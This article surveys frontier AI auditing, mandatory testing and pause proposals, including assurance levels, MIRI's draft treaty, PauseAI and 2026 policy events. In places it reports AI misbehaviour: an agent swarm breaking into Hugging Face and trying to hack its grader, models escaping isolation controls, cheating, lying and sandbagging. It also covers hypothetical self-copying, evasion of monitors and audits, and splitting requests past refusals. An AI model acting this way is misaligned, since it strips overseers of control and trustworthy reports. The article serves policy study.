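# Auditing and testing advanced AI, or pausing its development

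## What auditing, testing and pausing mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Some researchers and some of the companies' leaders think these models could soon cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them.

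People who share that worry disagree about the remedy. Some want institutions that inspect frontier AI: a profession of outside auditors, legally required tests, and agreements among companies and governments. Others want to stop development temporarily because no such institution can yet show that a powerful system is safe. A middle view is that development should continue until test results show that it should slow down or stop.

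### The life of a frontier model

Developers train a model on examples rather than writing its abilities by hand, then test it to find out what it has learned. Models sometimes develop new abilities that nobody predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm runs this data through a neural network and adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with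 the results. They then connect the model to tools such as web access and add filters that block harmful requests. The company can then use the model itself, which is called internal deployment, release it to customers, or do both. After release, the company monitors how people use the model and keeps updating it.

A pause would act earliest in this sequence, by preventing the training of models beyond some level. That level has become harder to set. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a ban on very large pre-training runs alone would still allow much progress to continue.

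Compulsory testing usually happens at the point of release, which may be too late. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. A model with the wrong goals might, for example, start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Auditors can in principle work at every stage, and Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

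### One claim and seven instruments

Suppose a company finishes a new model and announces that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Auditing, testing and pausing are different ways to respond to that claim.

Evaluation means testing or analysing an AI system, or a company's practices, to learn its abilities, behaviour or risks. To test a claim that a model cannot help novices with a dangerous laboratory task, evaluators might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group plans a harmless task of similar difficulty. They would also want a version of the model without safeguards, to learn whether it lacks the knowledge or merely refuses to share it. Users can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. If evaluators get the model to help even once, they have disproved the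 claim, but failure would leave some doubt, since the next tester may find a method that the last one missed.

Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. The checkers start from the company's own evidence and check whether the company ran the tests it describes, ran them on the version it plans to sell, and reported all the bad results. Even if the company reported its tests honestly, the model may still be dangerous, because the tests may have been too easy.

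In an audit, an outside party does both kinds of work, against a stated standard and with access to non-public information. Auditors of the weapon claim would read the raw test logs and interview the staff who ran the tests. They would check that the filters cover every product, and that a thief could not copy the weights and remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also state how much confidence their findings deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels. The "stated standard" is currently the weak part of the definition. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves.

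Some auditors now work as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months examining training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. The term "embedded" covers quite different arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but argued that they provide less than the employee-level access promised by the company's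 chief executive, Sam Altman.

An audit alone does not prevent a release. The company in the example could receive a damning report and release the model anyway. Mandatory testing is a legal duty to have a model tested before a stated step such as release, usually with a public power to block that step. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties of this kind for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under such a law, a qualified outsider would examine the model to check the company's claims about biological weapons. If the risk remained significant even with safeguards, a government agency could seek to stop the model's deployment. The model would still exist, though, and the company's own staff might already be using it.

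A pause stops the development of AI beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. If a pause had covered the model, the company would not have trained it, and nobody would need to judge whether the claim was true. This is much of why a pause appeals to people who distrust the tests. The drawback is that a pause also blocks models for which the claim would have been true.

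A conditional pause begins only when a named test result or event occurs. For example, a company might agree in advance to stop training more capable models if tests show that its current model makes novices markedly better at developing biological or chemical weapons, or if evaluators cannot rule this out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop such weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. The second condition would have required them to stop training more capable models, but the first might not have.

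Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the term prominent. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In the example, the company would keep building, but slowly enough to investigate the weapon claim properly before moving to a more capable system.

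### The four risks

Testing proposals usually focus on four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic chose these four for its framework because frontier AI could plausibly enable them in the near term and the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Auditing proposals can be broader, such as the one by Brundage and colleagues, which also covers theft of user data and social harms such as addiction to AI systems.

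The cyber risk is the least speculative. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that frontier models can find serious flaws in software at large scale. This ability helps both the people defending a hospital or power grid and the people attacking it. Attacks carried out by software can also spread faster than people can respond. With biological weapons, the fear is that the same skills that let a model speed up the search for drugs could make a dangerous virus cheaper and easier to develop, and nobody can recall a contagious virus once it is spreading.

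Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that the systems of the time were not capable of this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Later that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed observer's forecast, and the incident supports his concern about faulty goals more than his timing.

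Automated AI research appears on the list mainly because it could speed up the other three. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Each generation could shorten the wait for the next, leaving less time to test systems, pass laws or reconsider. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Outsiders have trouble checking how far this has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

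The evidence for the four is therefore uneven. There is solid empirical evidence for cyber risks, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Advocates of strong measures answer that society cannot wait for empirical evidence when the harm would be irreversible.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 accord

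In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available. Anthropic and other safety advocates instead supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53 in 2025, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei considered such laws inadequate, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for a system like aircraft certification, with compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block releases. On 12 September he called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call, according to White, in *AI leaders support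 call to slow pace of frontier development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluation but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American companies' warnings "fearmongering". At the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

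### What would have to be true

Some people who run frontier AI companies now support audits and a slower pace of development, and the debate has shifted to whether either would work. That depends on conditions we can state fairly precisely.

Inspection is enough only if tests reveal a dangerous ability or tendency before it does damage, even in a model that can tell it is being tested. Inspectors must see what the company sees and be free to report it. There must be enough of them, working to agreed standards, by the time the dangerous model arrives. Somebody must also have the power and the will to stop the company when the findings are bad. Inspection can fail if any one of these conditions isn't met. For example, an honest auditor will pass a dangerous model if the test is poor, and even a good test achieves little if the company is allowed to ignore the result.

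A pause depends more on politics than on tests at the start. Every developer able to exceed the pause's limit has to stop, or those who refuse will gain the lead. Governments need a way to detect secret training runs, and researchers have to use the time to make later systems safer. The end of the pause also needs planning, because computing power and new methods may accumulate in the meantime. This overhang could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes.

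Some of the disagreement is about what to do before the evidence is in, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Supporters of a pause would generally require developers to show that a system is safe before building it, whereas many inspection schemes let building go ahead unless someone finds a serious danger.

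Auditing and pausing also depend on each other more than their supporters tend to admit. A pause that lasts until developers can show their systems are safe requires tests that can show this and auditors whom rival companies and governments trust. A pause with a fixed end date only postpones that requirement. Auditors, in turn, will sooner or later fail a model that its developer badly wants to keep working on, and they will then need a way to keep development stopped, as advocates of a pause do.

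## The case for a pause

The argument for a pause has four steps:

1. AI systems able to cause a catastrophe may arrive soon.
2. Nobody can yet show that such a system is safe.
3. Some failures would be irreversible, so society cannot count on learning from accidents.
4. Development should therefore stop until developers can show that it is safe to continue.

Opponents part company with the argument at different steps, so a reply that satisfies one group may leave another unmoved.

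### How near the danger is

Advocates can argue for a pause without claiming that a catastrophe is likely, as long as the risk is too large to ignore. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They note that governments already require strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad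 as human extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. These probabilities are informed guesses, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk.

Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner, within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, so readers may wonder about its motives.

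Critics of this argument include Yann LeCun, who, as Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920" (quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*). Engineers in 1920 could not have made a jet engine safe because nobody had designed one. The comparison has become harder to defend. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) notes that several frontier companies have reported models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacked outside systems. These incidents do not prove that a catastrophe is close, but they give researchers and regulators real misbehaviour to study.

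### Why nobody can show that a system is safe

AI developers cannot explain how a model works in the way that engineers can usually explain why a bridge stands up. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights automatically, and nobody can read a model's goals from those numbers or edit them to install a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues infer from developers' struggles with easier problems that they are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Users can trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. This is good evidence that current methods are unreliable, though a model that cheats on a programming task is a long way from one that could overpower its operators.

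Testing can reveal risks but gives too coarse an understanding of a model to guarantee safety, according to the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. For the most advanced systems, the scientists want developers to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

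Many opponents of a pause deny that such an analysis has to come before the system is built, though few claim that anyone can already produce one. They expect researchers to learn how to control powerful models by studying them, and perhaps by using them to do alignment research. Amodei made this kind of objection to the 2023 letter, arguing that weak models could teach researchers little about strong ones.

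Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has aligned them. There could still be a range of capability in between, where models can help with alignment but can't yet escape control. Nobody knows whether that range exists or how wide it is, and the two sides disagree about whether to rely on it.

### Why accidents may not be good teachers

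People made aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes. That method works when enough people survive each failure to fix its cause. If an AI system took control permanently, people could not correct the mistake and try again. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) therefore urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

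Training a dangerous model may be hard to reverse, even before anyone uses it. A thief who copies the weights has them for good, and later improvements in technique could make the stolen model more dangerous. Scher and colleagues add that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which requires much more intrusive supervision. They see this as a reason to stop early rather than wait until a model looks dangerous.

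The main alternative is to build defences and adapt, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. On this view, AI will help attackers, but it will also help defenders repair software and develop vaccines. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons are cheap to use and extremely difficult to defend against, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders eventually win. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology will prove catastrophic. Their examples don't support so strong a claim, because apart from biological weapons and cyberattacks, most are technologies that do not exist. But the argument for a pause requires only a serious possibility of irreversible harm.

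### From danger to a stop

A person could accept all of this and still oppose a pause. Advocates tend to argue from the chance of catastrophe if development continues, but a pause helps only if it reduces that chance, and it is worthwhile only if the reduction outweighs the benefits that people lose by waiting. If careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, a pause could even make catastrophe more likely.

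According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. MIRI's position is similar. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so they too want a global halt. Amodei and MIRI disagree largely about what to do without a global agreement.

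Other opponents think a pause would do too much harm, for example by delaying medical discoveries until it is too late for people who are now ill. Ralston replies that developers can still build specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that businesses have barely begun to use today's general models. This reduces the harm from a pause but doesn't remove it, since a more capable general model might make discoveries that specialised ones would miss.

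### What the main proposals would stop

The early demand was for a short halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and people could keep using existing systems.

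The letter also called for auditing. It asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, rigorously audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and it set six months as the minimum length of the pause without saying what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then.

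The letter has 31,810 signatures, but OpenAI still released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and Futurism's *Steves Unite* concluded that the letter "pretty much did nothing". It did start a public argument, and more cautious statements followed. Later in 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That statement proposed no policy, so people could sign it without endorsing a pause.

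In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, with conditions instead of a time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported an unusual range of signatories, including the political strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign, as Futurism noted, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

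Signature counts vary by date and web page. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch. The statement's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters, updated in or after March 2026, gives 134,015.

The statement is easier to support than to apply because it permits everything short of superintelligence, and developers cannot reliably predict which training run will produce it. A company could keep building stronger models while insisting that the next one would not be superintelligent.

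PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants to stop the training of any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (roughly, its weights), uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities (PauseAI, 2024). Anthropic's proposed testing law also starts at 10²⁵ operations, but it would require an outside examination rather than impose a ban. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, and an international agency to approve new training runs and releases. Countries such as the United States could begin on their own. Developers could resume only if they could guarantee safety and keep the systems under democratic control, and PauseAI accepts that this may never happen. An April revision of the proposal, PauseAI (2026), would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman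 system, for instance because they object to the values its builders gave it.

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed of these proposals and in some ways the strictest. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. Smaller runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

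Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount of computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after little more than two years, a run at the treaty's limit would match a present-day run ten times as large. After five years, it would match one about 240 times as large. A limit on training alone would therefore weaken steadily, so the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

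The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that acts by unanimous consent, and other countries would join later. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded university laboratories but few households. If anyone inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

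MIRI's proposed halt has no set end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, scientific consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

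Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their plan, and they suggest smaller steps first, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Delay may already have weakened the plan, which mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would need tighter control over the use of existing models once these could substantially automate AI development. If Amodei is right about how much AI now speeds up its own development, the plan may need the more intrusive measures they hoped to avoid.

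A bill in the United States Congress would end its pause much sooner than MIRI's, which would last until scientists had solved much of the underlying problem. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so that an inspection system is in place before development continues. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported the bill's launch on 23 September and described its separate ban on superintelligence as permanent. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence very broadly, to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so a court might find that some current models qualify.

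### Partial pauses and the power to stop

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made a more hesitant case in 2023. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause immediately. The pause would cover general improvements in AI, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and research into better algorithms. Developers would take a small step forward whenever they could show that it carried negligible catastrophic risk, then pause again. He thought this could plausibly go on for decades.

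Unlike Amodei, Karnofsky thought that researchers could already learn a great deal about alignment from the models of 2023, and that a modest increase in scale might produce a dangerous model. Companies' security was also too weak to protect such a model from theft.

But he doubted that campaigners would get the pause he wanted. If only some countries acted, researchers might move to others. If a ban covered large training runs but not work on chips and algorithms, progress might be extraordinarily fast once it ended. Badly enforced rules could drive cautious people out of the field while reckless ones raced ahead.

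Karnofsky thought an American law against training beyond the existing frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly limit the risks. He would have welcomed it even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. As a compromise, he supported company policies with conditional pauses, which he expected to attract people who would reject an immediate halt.

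A government that shares this uncertainty can still prepare. To have the option of a pause, officials need to know where the large clusters of chips are and who is using them for training, and they need legal power to order a halt at short notice. They could hardly arrange all this during an emergency. Scher and colleagues add that the task gets harder as chips spread and governments acquire reasons to build secret facilities. Campaigners make a similar argument about politics in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, saying that a movement must be ready before a crisis suddenly makes new laws possible.

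These preparations are useful even to people who oppose a pause today, though a government could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think an uncontrolled race is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes these results and notes that people have many reasons for concern, including jobs and electricity use. None of the three answers mentions a pause, so the poll is better evidence of public support for slowing down than for stopping. PauseAI cites surveys in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause,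 but as a campaign group it has an interest in the result.

### Auditing as a substitute

Many people who want a pause also want audits, as the 2023 letter shows. They worry that governments will accept audits in place of a pause. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures and passed its tests, and the public may believe that somebody understands the model when nobody does. Karnofsky saw a similar danger in the company policies he supported, since governments might treat them as sufficient and not pass stricter laws. PauseAI wants independent testing before any release, but warns in its proposal that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough".

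Auditors can reply that an honest audit does not have to end in approval. An auditor may report that the tests were too weak, that the company withheld evidence, or that no available method could verify the company's claim. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would give auditors a standard way to express such doubts. Without auditors, the public would have to take the company's word. A public report that nobody can vouch for a model might even strengthen the case for a pause.

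This is a good answer to the charge that audits must mislead, provided that auditors are willing to publish such a verdict and readers notice it. But it doesn't settle what should happen next. Under PauseAI's proposal, a finding that nobody can tell whether a model is safe would be enough to keep development stopped. If the same finding came from an audit without legal force, the developer could continue.

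## The case for an auditing profession

People outside an AI company have no reliable way to check what it says about the safety of its models. They can take its word, or test its public products and guess at the rest. The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues is the fullest argument that a profession of independent auditors could check these claims reliably. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. AVERI's central idea, according to Fortune (2026), is that AI companies should not judge their own work.

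The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that examines how models work internally. These organisations stand to gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to treat the paper's forecasts with some care but does not weaken its arguments.

### Why publicity and self-testing fall short

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more than they do, but accept that some secrecy is legitimate, which rules out the simplest remedy of making companies publish everything. A detailed account of a model's safeguards helps people defeat them. A company's analysis of how someone might build a biological weapon is itself dangerous to publish, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Much of the remaining information is hard to interpret without expertise. Few readers of a raw test log could tell whether a model failed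 because it lacked a skill or because the testers had prompted it badly. The amount kept secret may also grow, since companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers.

A company's own staff can see all of this, but they have reasons to reach a convenient answer. Deadlines pressure safety teams to test less or approve early, and colleagues who share the same assumptions can stop questioning them. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator had come to let Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent it, certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

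Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private records in confidence and publishing a conclusion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. There is some evidence that outsiders catch problems that companies miss. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then fixed. Nobody knows how many problems both the institutes and the developers have missed.

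Governments could do all the auditing themselves, but they struggle to hire enough specialists or to keep up with new models. An agency with sole power over AI oversight might also abuse it. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligence. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the auditors depend on whoever pays them.

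The argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that outside checks would make sense even if AI were an ordinary technology like electricity, which produced its own safety-testing industry. He worries about the timing, because other technologies have usually come under serious scrutiny either slowly, over decades, or suddenly, after many people died. The United States, for example, began to require approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937.

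### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot while the company's researchers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. The company might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, making the findings out of date. Or the public product might have excellent security while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination, as when a program spreads a forbidden task over many conversations that each look innocent.

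The proposed audits would therefore cover three parts of a company. Auditors would examine its models and the software around them, including versions that only employees use. They would check its computing hardware, because records of chip activity may reveal an undisclosed training run or internal use. They would also study how the company makes decisions, including who can approve a release, what happens when safety staff object, and whether people follow the rules when a deadline is close. This last part helps auditors judge the rest of the evidence, since a reassuring safety report deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on an early launch.

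In an April *Scaling Laws* interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from auditing models to auditing organisations, along with weaknesses in the California and New York safety laws. The broader approach is sensible but harder to do well, because judging a company's safety culture takes interviews and discretion, while testers can count how often a model gives a forbidden answer. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues had found no outside assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture, and they say auditors still need a standard way to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement.

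They also want findings to expire. A company's governance may need a thorough review only once or twice a year, but a new model or a serious incident would prompt an immediate check, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes. If the company changed something important, its certificate would lapse until the auditors had checked again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be for a certificate to lapse.

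### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors might both report finding no serious problems, one after three weeks of questioning a chatbot and the other after three years inside the company. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to help readers distinguish such reports. Financial auditing shows why this matters, because the public tends to assume that an audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less. The costs and dates below are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who call the costs very uncertain.

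| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
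| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

To see what the levels mean in practice, suppose a company says, "We use our strongest internal model only under monitoring." The claim would be false if some employees ran the model with monitoring switched off, or if the company had a stronger model it had not mentioned.

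**AAL-1.** The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make some attempts to get past the safeguards, read the documents the company gives them and interview a few key staff. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. They should notice a dangerous ability that standard tests can reveal, or a glaring conflict between the company's policies and its documents. They may miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and will probably miss anything the company has deliberately hidden.

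An AAL-1 audit may not cover the internal model, since it usually concerns one system. If the audit does cover it, the auditors could report that the company has a written monitoring policy, that a manager has signed a statement saying staff follow it, and that they saw nothing to contradict this. They would be unlikely to discover that an engineer had turned off the monitoring at night.

**AAL-2.** The auditors now base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have checked themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests to confirm the results, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they are examining is the one people use. They also interview staff from several departments to learn whether daily practice matches the written policy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers such interviews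 essential. He told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that they can achieve no more with a million documents than with none.

To check the monitoring claim, the auditors could compare the model's usage records with the monitoring system's records for a sample of dates, and ask researchers how they use the model. They might find that monitoring covered every session they sampled, or that one team had an exemption. But they would still be assuming that the sample was typical and that the company was not actively deceiving them. Financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and audits at the two lower levels would have the same weakness.

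At **AAL-3**, the auditors can examine anything, and software monitors the company's models and computing between their visits. The auditors compare the amount of work the company's chips could have done with the jobs it has declared, so they no longer need its word that it has shown them everything. If the chips could have done much more, an undisclosed model might explain the difference. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the full report.

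The auditors could now say that they had seen every major training run, that none had produced a stronger model, and that monitoring had stayed on throughout. This would probably convince most people, but it would not convince someone who thought the company would take any opportunity to cheat, because the company might have tampered with the auditors' monitoring equipment.

**AAL-4.** The auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them and has plenty of money to do it. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control. The chips themselves produce signed records of what they run. Several teams of auditors work independently, visit without warning, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. They also take some chips apart, which destroys them, to look for tampering.

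At this level, the auditors could conclude that the company would almost certainly have been caught if it had secretly used a stronger model or switched off the monitoring. A rival government might accept that conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need audits of this kind. Some doubt would remain, because the company might have found a way to evade the audit that nobody else had thought of.

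None of these levels measures how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the monitoring was always on, even if the monitoring was too weak to catch a model hiding its intentions. Auditors could judge the monitoring's strength only as well as existing tests allow, so pause supporters' central objection applies at every level.

### Which level, and when

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. "Leading" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because several million dollars a year for auditing is only about 1% of $500 million, the annual AI revenue at which Anthropic's proposed testing law would start to apply.

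The estimate that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 depended on auditors agreeing on standard methods, and in September there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. Some embedded evaluators already have deeper access than AAL-1 requires. But without shared methods, readers will find it hard to compare different evaluators' conclusions.

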